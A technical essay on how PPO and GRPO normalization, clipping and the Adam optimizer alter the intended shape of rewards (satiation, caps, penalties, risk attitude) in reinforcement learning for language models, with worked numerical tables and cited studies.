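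Large rewards can slow the critic's learning. The reference code clips the critic's loss so that moving a prediction more than about 0.2 from its old value in one round of updates doesn't lower the loss any further. A critic that starts near 0 and should predict 100 would need roughly 500 rounds. Scaling the rewards makes this limit less severe, which may be one reason scaling helps. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) found in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that clipping the critic's loss hurt performance. They trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots, and normalizing the critic's targets was crucial on two robots and significantly harmful on another. They suspected that normalization changes how quickly the critic learns.

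Compressing the critic's targets is another way to handle large rewards. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* tested this and other methods from DreamerV3, an agent designed to work across many tasks with the same settings. The methods did not generally improve on PPO, but they did help on Atari without reward clipping. With $\lambda = 1$, compression affects only the baseline, so it cannot give PPO the attitude to risk that squashed values gave DQN.

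### Dividing by one standard deviation for the whole batch

Next, the code subtracts the mean advantage and divides by the standard deviation. Take two batches of four advantages, one early in training and one late:

| Batch | Advantages | Standard deviation | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −2, −1, 1, 2 | 1.58 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |
| Late | −0.02, −0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.0158 | −1.26, −0.63, 0.63, 1.26 |

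Within each batch, the largest advantage is still twice the next one, so normalization preserves relative sizes as well as rank. It also preserves a tenfold difference in stakes between two prompts in the same batch, which GRPO removes by dividing each prompt's advantages by a separate number. But the differences in the late batch were a hundred times smaller than those in the early batch, and normalization makes the two batches identical.

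Advantage normalization removes much of the intended effect of a satiating reward. Once a reviewer has improved from finding one fault to finding five, further improvement adds little reward under $u$, and its raw advantages are small. Normalization scales them up to the same spread as at the start of training. Satiation still affects comparisons between one-fault and five-fault reviews in the same batch, but it no longer makes the updates smaller as the whole policy improves.

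Normalizing by minibatch can change the relative sizes of advantages across a batch. The reference settings for simulated robots split 2,048 steps into 32 minibatches of 64, and the code normalizes each separately. Suppose a penalty gives one step an advantage of −100, while the other steps have advantages of +1 or −1 in roughly equal numbers. Normalization changes the −100 to −7.9, but advantages in the other 31 minibatches stay near ±1. The penalty therefore weighs about 8 times as much as a step in those minibatches, instead of 100 times.

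Making the penalty larger barely helps. An advantage of −1,000 also becomes −7.9, because no single value among $n$ can be more than about $\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. The larger penalty instead shrinks the difference between good and bad ordinary steps in that minibatch from 0.16 to 0.016. Normalizing over all 2,048 steps would preserve the ratio of about 100 to 1, but the penalty would still shrink every other advantage in the batch.

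The division also makes normalization more than a baseline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that normalization changes the exact direction of the gradient, and that the statistics of small minibatches are noisy. A batch that happens to contain an extreme event has a larger divisor, so that event counts for less in the average over batches.

### What happened when researchers removed the normalization

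*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested the loss of shrinkage directly. It trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematical problems that the model could already solve some of the time, so a sound method should learn to solve nearly all of them. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Training lasted 1,500 rounds, with 1,024 responses in each.

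Normalizing advantages across the batch turned small residual advantages into a large training signal as the model approached full marks, while unnormalized advantages stayed small and stable. Training reward was about the same either way, but the model trained without normalization did better on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition outside the training data. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a reduced risk of overfitting.

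A simple calculation shows why the signal grows. If every problem has the same success rate and the critic predicts it perfectly, the advantages are:

| Success rate | Success, raw | Failure, raw | Success, normalized | Failure, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.90 | 0.33 | −3.00 |
| 99% | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.10 | −9.95 |

As the success rate rises from 50 to 99 percent, the raw advantage of a failure roughly doubles, but its normalized advantage grows tenfold. A mistaken grade or an unlucky sample then has ten times as much influence on the update.

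Qi and colleagues also object to subtracting the batch mean, since this can turn a small positive advantage negative. This objection is weaker than the case against dividing by the standard deviation. By the baseline proof, the subtraction has almost no effect on the average gradient, so the objection has to be about learning dynamics of the kind Chung and colleagues studied.

On a larger set of 40,300 problems, restoring normalization made the advantages grow less than in the small test, and removing it brought only modest gains. Qi and colleagues think this is because training had not fully converged. Their experiments also replaced PPO's limit on probability ratios with a limit on changes in probability. A reward of 0 or 1 has no curvature for normalization to remove, so the ablation is evidence about shrinkage over time, not about satiating rewards in general.

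Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues (2021) had already noted this effect in *Muesli*. They divided advantages by a moving estimate of their standard deviation and observed that the normalized advantages do not become small even when the policy is close to optimal. They relied on a falling learning rate to make training converge. The reference PPO code also lowers its learning rate steadily to zero, so updates shrink because training is nearly over, whether or not the policy could still improve.

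Normalization can still help. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that normalizing per minibatch made little difference, but Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, found that normalization raised PPO's score when they tuned four settings separately for each of five simulated robots. It also made PPO more dependent on that tuning. Adkins and colleagues had switched off reward scaling and reward clipping, which may explain part of the disagreement.

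They also tested DreamerV3's alternative, which divides advantages by the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, but never by less than a fixed threshold. If the threshold is 1 and returns differ by 0.04, advantages of ±0.02 stay at ±0.02. The method can therefore preserve the shrinkage of advantages late in training if the threshold suits the reward's scale. It also raised tuned scores, but it increased the dependence on tuning by a larger amount.

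### The limit on probability ratios

PPO makes several updates from the same batch. With $\rho$ as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, it maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

usually with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At the first update $\rho = 1$, so nothing is clipped and the advantage has its full effect. Once an action with a positive advantage passes $\rho = 1.2$, its contribution to the gradient is zero. An action with an advantage of 10 gets there sooner than one with an advantage of 1, but given enough updates both can end up near 1.2. In that case, mostly the sign of the advantage survives.

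How often different advantages reach the same limit depends on the number of updates per batch. With the reference settings for simulated robots, PPO goes through each batch ten times in 32 minibatches, which makes 320 updates. Qi and colleagues made only four per batch, so there was less opportunity for this to happen.

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, built a task in which PPO can get stuck on mediocre actions. Out of 100 actions, half give a reward of 0, nearly all the rest give about 0.5, and one gives 1. In batches that miss the best action, PPO raises the probability of the mediocre ones as far as ratio clipping allows, which makes the best action even rarer. PPO got stuck in about half of the runs. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, it still failed in 15 percent of runs, while a version with a KL penalty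 instead of ratio clipping succeeded in all 20.

Hsu and colleagues and Engstrom and colleagues both stress that the limit does not guarantee small updates either, because it does not restrict the length of a single step. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the limit. A very large advantage can therefore still cause a large jump, unless a later step shortens it.

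### Gradient clipping and Adam

Gradient clipping scales the whole gradient down to a length of 0.5 if it is longer than that. Every sample's contribution to a minibatch shrinks by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. But the reference code computes a single length for the policy's and critic's gradients combined. If the policy's gradient has length 0.3 and the critic's has length 4, the code multiplies both by about 0.125, which reduces the policy's to about 0.037. Large raw rewards can therefore weaken the policy's update by making the critic's errors larger, even after the code has normalized the advantages. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that gradient clipping gave a small improvement and that the exact threshold made little difference.

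The last step is Adam, the optimizer that most PPO code uses. For each weight it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and a running average $v$ of its square. Leaving out a correction for the first few updates, the rule is

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad \Delta\theta = \alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient is 100 times larger, then $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ are both 100 times larger, and the step is almost unchanged. Adam therefore cancels a constant change in the reward's scale even if the code never normalizes anything. The loss may also contain terms that do not depend on the reward, such as a bonus for keeping the policy varied. Adam rescales the combined gradient, so the reward's scale still matters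 relative to those terms.

Shrinking rewards can permanently make the steps smaller only when gradients fall to around $\epsilon$ or below. With PPO's $\epsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, a steady gradient of $10^{-3}$ produces 99 percent of a full step, one of $10^{-5}$ produces half, and one of $10^{-7}$ produces 1 percent. With PyTorch's default of $10^{-8}$, the gradient of $10^{-7}$ would still produce 91 percent.

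Above that floor, Adam takes time to cancel a change in the scale of the gradients. With the common setting $\beta_2 = 0.999$, if gradients suddenly become 100 times smaller, $\sqrt{v}$ takes about 9,200 updates to fall by the same factor, and until then the steps are too small. The small test by Qi and colleagues lasted 6,000 updates. At that setting, a fall in the advantages late in the run would have shrunk the weight updates roughly in proportion, which may be why removing batch normalization had a visible effect even though Adam also rescales. Adam would mostly cancel a decline spread over tens of thousands of updates.

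Adam also rescales the update to each weight separately. If payment-software prompts and hobby-script prompts changed entirely different weights, Adam would cancel a tenfold difference in stakes between them. In a real network the two kinds of prompt share most weights, so part of the difference should survive, but how much is hard to predict from the reward function alone.

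## Checking group-relative advantages in GRPO

PPO code divides a whole batch of advantages by one number, but GRPO normalizes each prompt's group separately. With the group's mean and standard deviation written out, as in the analysis by Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j (r_j - m)^2}.$$

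### Why level and scale drop out

Suppose that a designer replaces each reward $r_i$ with $a r_i + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $am + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $as$, so the new advantage is

$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a m + b)}{a s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s} = A_i.$$

Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, therefore doesn't change the updates. Scores from 0 to 1 and from −500 to 500 produce the same updates if they space the outcomes in the same proportions.

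Conversely, if two groups of rewards give the same non-zero advantages, one group is an affine transformation of the other. Within a group, GRPO therefore removes only the level and scale of the rewards. This takes away two of the $G$ degrees of freedom in a group of $G$ rewards. A group of 64 keeps 62 degrees of freedom to describe the reward's shape, while a group of two keeps only the order of its rewards.

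This invariance applies to the total reward. If several rewards are added together, rescaling only one of them changes the advantages, as Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) point out in *MO-GRPO*.

The group mean differs from the baselines in the previous section because it includes the rollout's own reward. Without the division by $s$, this multiplies the average update by $1 - 1/G$ without changing its direction, as long as each reward depends only on its own response. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, studied rewards that break this condition, such as a bonus for answers that differ from the rest of the group. In a group of two, both answers receive the same bonus, so subtracting the mean removes it. In a group of eight, the bonus keeps three sevenths of its proper weight. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters to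 reproduce the spread of human answers to survey questions, using two samples per question. GRPO without the division raised the squared error from 0.20 to 0.49, because the model collapsed onto the majority answer. A corrected estimator lowered the error to 0.08.

### The same curve at two levels

The code reviewer from the first section names $x$ real faults and receives a reward of $u(x) = 1 - \exp(-x)$. Suppose four reviews of one program find 1, 2, 3 and 4 faults. Their rewards are 0.632, 0.865, 0.950 and 0.982, with a mean of 0.857 and a standard deviation of 0.137. The advantages are therefore −1.65, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91.

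Much later in training, four reviews find 9, 10, 11 and 12 faults. Their rewards all lie between 0.9998 and 1, and the gaps between them are about 3,000 times smaller than before. But the advantages are exactly the same, because

$$u(x+8) = (1 - e^{-8}) + e^{-8}\,u(x),$$

which is an affine change of $u(x)$ with $a = e^{-8} \approx 1/2981$.

| Reward | Faults found | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
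| $x$ | 9, 10, 11, 12 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| $1 - \exp(-x)$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.65, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 |
| $1 - \exp(-x)$ | 9, 10, 11, 12 | −1.65, 0.05, 0.68, 0.91 |
| $\ln(1+x)$ | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −1.47, −0.29, 0.55, 1.20 |
| $\ln(1+x)$ | 9, 10, 11, 12 | −1.38, −0.41, 0.48, 1.30 |

GRPO's normalization preserves the curvature of $u$ within a group. The review with the second-lowest count gets a clearly negative advantage under the linear reward but almost no advantage under $u$, where two thirds of the range of advantages lies between the lowest count and the next. However, normalization removes the satiation between levels. The designer chose $u$ so that a reviewer who already finds nine faults would get almost no extra reward for a tenth, yet GRPO pushes this reviewer toward twelve faults as hard as it pushed the beginner toward four.

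The exponential curve has the same bend everywhere, since each step is 37 percent of the one before. Most other satiating curves straighten out as they flatten. One example is the logarithm, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues apply to positive rewards. In the table, its advantages at 9 to 12 faults have moved most of the way to those of the raw count. At high counts, a logarithmic reward therefore produces nearly the same updates as a linear one.

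Satiation between levels does affect the advantages when one group spans both levels. If four reviews find 1, 9, 10 and 12 faults, their advantages under $u$ are −1.73, 0.577, 0.577 and 0.578, so the three good reviews get almost the same advantage. Such groups become rare once the policy reliably finds many faults, which is when satiation was supposed to take effect.

*DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO as reinforcing responses according to the varying magnitudes of their rewards, but this is correct only within a group. In its experiments, GRPO did better than Online RFT, which reinforces all correct answers equally and ignores incorrect ones. This is weak evidence that magnitudes matter, because GRPO also penalizes bad answers.

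### The constant that prevents division by zero

When all rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Most code avoids this by dividing by $s + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This multiplies every advantage by $s/(s+\epsilon)$, which stays close to 1 until the spread of the rewards falls to about the size of $\epsilon$. As a side effect, the constant restores some of the lost satiation.

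| Faults found | Standard deviation of $u$ | Advantage left, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ | Advantage left, $\epsilon = 0.000001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.137 | 99.9% | 100% |
| 6–9 | 0.00092 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 9–12 | 0.000046 | 31% | 98% |
| 13–16 | 0.00000084 | 0.8% | 46% |

With a constant of 0.0001, the reviews that find 9 to 12 faults get advantages of −0.52, 0.02, 0.21 and 0.29. The advantages shrank by a factor of only about three, although the raw gaps shrank by a factor of 3,000.

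Current libraries tend to use smaller constants. The default is 0.000001 in both verl, ByteDance's open-source training library, and ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage* module. At that setting, the constant doesn't halve the advantages until the reviewer finds about 13 faults per program. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* skips the division when a group's standard deviation is zero.

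A fixed constant also makes the advantages depend on the reward's scale again. Dividing $u$ by 100 and keeping the constant at 0.000001 gives the same advantages as leaving $u$ alone and using 0.0001. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds the constant to the variance, under the square root. A value of 0.000001 there would leave 5 percent of the advantage at 9 to 12 faults, compared with 98 percent when the constant is added outside the root, as in the code.

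Rounding also caps the soft curve at 18 faults in 32-bit floating point. Neighbouring numbers in that format are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1, so $u(18)$ and everything above it round to exactly 1.

The verl code calculates the standard deviation with $G - 1$ instead of $G$, which multiplies all advantages by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$. In a group of two rollouts with different rewards, the advantages are therefore ±0.71 instead of ±1, but the ratios between advantages within a group stay the same. If a group contains only one rollout, verl sets the mean to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so the raw reward passes through with its full shape, including its level.

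### When only the ranking gets through

In a group of two, each reward differs from the mean by half the gap between the rewards, and the standard deviation is also half the gap. This is why the pairs in the first section all came out at ±1. Vojnovic and Yun note that only the sign of the difference remains, as do Gao and colleagues.

Larger groups also lose the size of the gap if only two different rewards occur. When $k$ of the $G$ rollouts succeed, the advantages are

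$$A_{\text{success}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

In a group of eight with two successes, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. With six successes, the values are 0.58 and −1.73. When there are only two possible rewards, the advantages depend only on the share of successes in the group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a modified version of GRPO, scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one −1. Scoring them 1 and 0, or 1 and −10, would give identical advantages.

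The −10 penalty changes the advantages when a group contains a third outcome. Suppose a model can also decline to answer, for a reward of 0, and one group contains a correct answer, a refusal and a wrong answer. If the wrong answer scores −1, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If it scores −10, they are 0.81, 0.60 and −1.41, so the refusal gets substantial reinforcement. A designer who uses a heavy penalty to discourage guessing therefore gets the intended effect only in groups with all three outcomes. In a group with only refusals and wrong answers, penalties of −1 and −10 produce the same advantages.

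Group normalization can even change how answers rank when each reasoning step gets its own reward, a set-up called process supervision. *DeepSeekMath* pools the step rewards of all the rollouts in a group, subtracts the pooled mean from each, and divides by the pooled standard deviation. A step's advantage is the sum of these normalized rewards from that step to the end. Suppose one answer has two steps scoring 0.8 each and another has four steps scoring 0.6 each. The longer answer has the higher total, 2.4 against 1.6. But the pooled mean is 0.667, so all its steps are below average, and its first step gets an advantage of −2.83 while the shorter answer's first step gets +2.83. As in the PPO example with a bonus for stalling, subtracting a constant from every step changes the task when the number of steps varies. This may be welcome if the designer cares about the average quality of the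 steps rather than their total reward.

### A gamble that the reward function rejects

Reward functions are often curved to control an agent's attitude to risk, but the effect of that curvature in GRPO depends heavily on group size. Vojnovic and Yun analyse the smallest and largest groups when the same response can receive different rewards by chance. For groups of two, the average update favours whichever response is more likely to receive the higher reward. As groups become very large, $m$ approaches the policy's average reward on the prompt and $s$ approaches the standard deviation of that reward. The average update then favours the response with the higher expected reward, which depends on the full curvature of the reward function.

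Suppose an agent can take \$40 for sure or a 60 percent chance of \$100 and otherwise nothing. To make the agent cautious, the designer sets the reward to the square root of the money. The sure \$40 earns a reward of $\sqrt{40} \approx 6.3$. The gamble earns 10 with a probability of 0.6, an average of 6.0, so the sure \$40 has the higher expected reward.

In a group of two with one gamble and one sure sum, the gamble gets an advantage of +1 when it wins, which happens 60 percent of the time, and −1 when it loses, so its average advantage is +0.2. Pairs with two gambles or two sure sums contribute nothing on average, so training makes the gamble more and more likely. Any other increasing reward function would have the same effect. With groups of two, training would favor even a 51 percent chance of \$41 over a sure \$40, although the gamble's expected reward is only about half as large.

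Between the two extremes, exact enumeration of the possible groups gives the following averages for a policy that gambles half the time:

| Group size | Average advantage of the gamble | Average advantage of the sure sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 8 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Very large | −0.05 | +0.05 |

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* uses eight rollouts per prompt by default. The same enumeration shows that, at this group size, the average update still favours the gamble whatever the policy's current mix of the two options.

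Dividing by the spread of rewards in each group causes this. A failed gamble earns 6.3 less than the sure sum, and a successful one earns only 3.7 more. But a failed gamble also widens the spread in its group, so the divisor is large and the loss shrinks. If all the gambles in a group succeed, the spread is narrow and the division magnifies their gain.

### Why a larger penalty stops helping

As with PPO's minibatches, the division limits the size of an advantage, here to at most $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$. To see why, let $d$ be the distance of one reward from the mean. The other $G-1$ distances must add up to $-d$, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, at $d^2/(G-1)$. Therefore

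$$G s^2 \;\ge\; d^2 + \frac{d^2}{G-1} = \frac{G\,d^2}{G-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{|d|}{s} \le \sqrt{G-1}.$$

The largest absolute value an advantage can have is 2.65 in a group of eight, 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64. If seven rollouts in a group of eight have equal rewards and the last one scores 10 points less, its advantage is −2.65 and each of the others has an advantage of +0.38. If it scores 1,000 points less, all eight advantages stay the same.

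When the other rewards differ, a larger penalty does harm, as it did in PPO. Take four correct answers scoring 1, three wrong answers scoring 0, and one rollout that breaks a rule:

| Penalty | Rule-breaker | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −2.62 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| −1,000 | −2.65 | 0.376 | 0.379 |

Making the penalty a hundred times larger hardly changes the advantage of the rule-breaking response. But it reduces the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers from 0.28 to 0.003, so training now reinforces both almost equally. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, as one reward moves away from the rest, its advantage approaches the limit and the differences among the other responses' advantages shrink to zero.

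They also prove that replacing the mean with a reference value that ignores outliers cannot solve the problem by itself. If the whole group shares one divisor, either the outlier's advantage grows without limit or the differences among the rest disappear. Their own method also squashes each reward's distance from the reference value before dividing. This suits the outliers they designed it for, which come from grading errors, but it would also cap a penalty that a designer made large on purpose.

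The limit can matter a lot when disasters are rare. Suppose a risky action has a 99 percent chance of earning 1 and a 1 percent chance of earning −1,000, while a safe action always earns 0. The risky action's average reward is about −9. With groups of 64 and a policy split evenly between the two actions, about 73 percent of groups contain no disaster. The advantages of the risky rollouts add up to about +32 in those groups and only about −4 in the groups with a disaster, so the average update strongly pushes the policy towards the risky action. Raising the penalty to −1,000,000 would not change this. A designer can give disasters more weight by sampling much larger groups, which takes much more compute, or by making disasters more common in the training data.

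### A hard cap still stops the updates

GRPO treats a hard cap differently from a soft curve. Under the capped reward $c(x) = \min(x, 3)/3$, if every review in a group finds at least three faults, their rewards are all equal and the prompt has no effect on the policy, apart from any KL penalty, which is off by default in Hugging Face's trainer. The cap therefore preserves satiation between levels, which the exponential curve could not.

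As the policy approaches the cap, more groups have zero variance, but the advantages in the other groups do not shrink. If each review has a 10 percent chance of falling short of the cap, 57 percent of groups of eight contain a mix of reviews that reach it and reviews that do not. If the chance is 1 percent, about 8 percent do. When only one review in a group of eight falls short, its advantage is −2.65, whether it missed the cap by three faults or by one.

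Capped reviews get zero advantage only if every reward in the group is exactly equal. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.001 for tidy formatting, reviews that have all reached the cap may still differ by 0.001, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that difference up to full-size advantages. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer logs the share of samples whose group has a standard deviation of zero, which shows whether the cap is producing exact ties.

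ModelScope's module can skip any group whose reward standard deviation is at or below an optional threshold. This could make a reward that levels off gradually act as if it had a hard cap. With $u$ and a threshold of 0.001, for example, training would use a group of reviews that find 5 to 8 faults but skip a group that finds 6 to 9.

### Filtering and artificial failures

Engineers who want the highest possible test scores regard zero-variance groups as wasted compute. *DAPO* notes that these groups become more common during training, which makes the gradient weaker and noisier. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards every prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. NVIDIA's library has a version that selects prompts by the standard deviation of their rewards, so it would also discard a group whose answers have all reached the cap on a graded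 reward.

Suppose the reviewer has reached the cap on 90 percent of its prompts. In a batch of 512 prompts, only about 51 then have non-zero advantages, and the average gradient over the batch is about a tenth of its earlier size. With dynamic sampling, the code draws about 5,120 prompts to find 512 with non-zero advantages, and the gradient returns to full size. The filter removes the slowdown that the cap would otherwise cause by filling the batch with groups in which some reviews still score below the cap. It doesn't push any review past the cap, because capped groups contribute nothing with or without the filter.

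In *DAPO*, adding dynamic sampling raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 from 42 to 50. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) calls this the largest contribution to *DAPO*'s improvement over GRPO. The size of this gain depends on the order of the changes, though, because dynamic sampling came last, after four others had raised the score from 30 to 42. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling held back further improvement once accuracy had peaked, at around step 75. It suggests that the filter may remove all the correct responses to a prompt and leave the inferior ones. *DAPO* discards whole prompts, so this objection may not apply to its version.

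Other methods bring the capped prompts back into training. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 4,300 mathematics problems that the model had solved in all eight attempts before this training. They told the model to write two deliberately wrong solutions to each problem and grouped these with six correct ones. By the formula for binary rewards, each correct solution then gets an advantage of +0.58 instead of zero. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 28.9 to 31.5 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 38.7 to 41.2 for one with 4 billion.

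The content of the wrong solutions mattered, because when Yang and colleagues kept the correct reasoning and replaced only the final answer, both models did worse than with ordinary GRPO. The full method looks useful for building mathematical skill. But if a designer capped the reward to mark where a result is good enough, the method would undo the cap, because responses that have reached the maximum would again receive positive advantages.

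They also tried adding $k$ imaginary rollouts with a reward of zero to the calculation. This gives each of the $G$ correct rollouts an advantage of

$$A_+(k) = \sqrt{\frac{k(G+k-1)}{G(G+k)}},$$

which is 0.33 for one imaginary failure in a group of eight real rollouts and 0.97 for eight. On the larger model, every version of this scored below ordinary GRPO, with averages between 32.4 and 36.6. On the smaller model, three imaginary failures raised the average to 30.7. Yang and colleagues explain the poor results by the lack of any distinction among the correct rollouts, which all receive the same advantage. The baseline proof in the previous section points the same way: an equal advantage for every sampled response has an average gradient of zero. Here only all-correct groups receive it, so a small push toward correct answers remains, but that push fades as the success rate nears 100 percent.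 Most of what the imaginary failures add is then sampling noise, which reinforces whichever correct answers happened to come up.

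## Checking trade-offs between prompts, reward terms and the KL penalty

A satiating reward makes the code reviewer's twelfth fault worth almost nothing, but this small reward difference restrains the policy only when something else outweighs it, such as a prompt where the reviewer still does badly, a second reward term, or the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. In GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation can change which outweighs the other in each case.

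### Two tasks on different scales

Suppose a training set mixes a task scored from 0 to 1 with a task scored from 0 to 100. If scores are distributed the same way across both ranges, GRPO gives the two tasks the same advantages, so they have equal influence. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the second task's advantages would be a hundred times larger. Equal influence is an improvement if the scales differ only because two graders report their scores differently. But if a designer chose the larger scale because the second task matters more, GRPO removes that weighting.

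Cesista (2025) objects in *GRPO's Main Flaw* that a group with scores of −1, 0 and 1 gets the same advantages as one with scores of −5, 0 and 5. He is concerned about agents that carry out several tasks in one rollout, where −5 means the agent failed at everything. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes the relative weight of prompts when reasoning models are trained on a single right-or-wrong score, a case where he thought the problem didn't matter.

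### The weight that division gives each prompt

Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$. The reward has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so in a very large group the advantage is $(r-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting $p$ doesn't change the average gradient, and the average of $r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is $\nabla_\theta p$. The average update is therefore

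$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, the prompt's gradient would be $\nabla_\theta p$. The division multiplies it by $w(p) = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50 percent, 3.33 at 10 or 90 percent, and 10.05 at 1 or 99 percent.

This weight is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO with large groups maximizes the average of that function over prompts instead of the average success rate. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows more generally that the choice of advantage determines which increasing function of the success rate training maximizes. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2026) calls such a function a surrogate reward.

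Normalization therefore replaces the reward's original shape with the arcsine curve, which is steep near success rates of 0 and 1 and flatter in between. Going from 90 to 100 percent success accounts for 20 percent of the curve's total rise, and the last percentage point alone accounts for 6 percent. A designer who thinks 90 percent is good enough would want a curve that flattens there, but this one gets steeper.

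Small groups weaken the effect considerably. Enumerating all possible groups gives these average weights:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 | Very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.1 |

At a 99 percent success rate, most groups of eight contain no failure and so have no effect. As the success rate approaches 100 percent, the average weight approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is also the largest magnitude a single advantage can have.

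### The Dr. GRPO objection

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this weighting a question-level difficulty bias. Its alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's division by response length. With that division, each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty that a token in a 100-token wrong answer gets for the same advantage, so training does less to discourage long wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same length division in the PPO code of five open-source libraries.

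In the main comparison of Dr. GRPO with GRPO, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned from competition mathematics problems with rewards of 1 and 0. Dr. GRPO preserved reasoning performance and made wrong answers substantially shorter. This supports the argument that dividing by response length encourages long wrong answers. But Dr. GRPO also removed the division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the experiment is weak evidence about how that division affects the weighting of prompts.

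Dividing by the group's standard deviation increases the relative influence of nearly decided prompts, but evenly split prompts still have more. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, overstates this difficulty bias when it describes GRPO as strongly emphasizing prompts that are almost decided and nearly ignoring contested ones. In a group with seven successes and one failure, the failure gets a large advantage of −2.65, but each success gets only 0.38. The average absolute advantage is therefore 0.66, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. Without the division, the averages would be 0.22 and 0.5. Division thus raises the nearly decided group's influence from 44 to 66 percent of the evenly split group's.

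Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove an exact version of this for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of a group's correct and wrong responses. If $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct, the group's update under GRPO is

$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

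Subtracting only the mean gives a gradient of $\sigma^2(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$ for each prompt, and also dividing by $\sigma$ gives $\sigma(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards the groups where $\sigma = 0$.

DAPO still divides by $\sigma$ and replaces discarded groups with groups from other prompts, so the relative weights of prompts stay as GRPO set them. All three are therefore not quite settings of one dial. Code that instead redraws answers to the same prompt until the group contains both correct and incorrect answers would change those weights. With groups of eight, the weight at a 99 percent success rate would rise from 2.6 to about 34.

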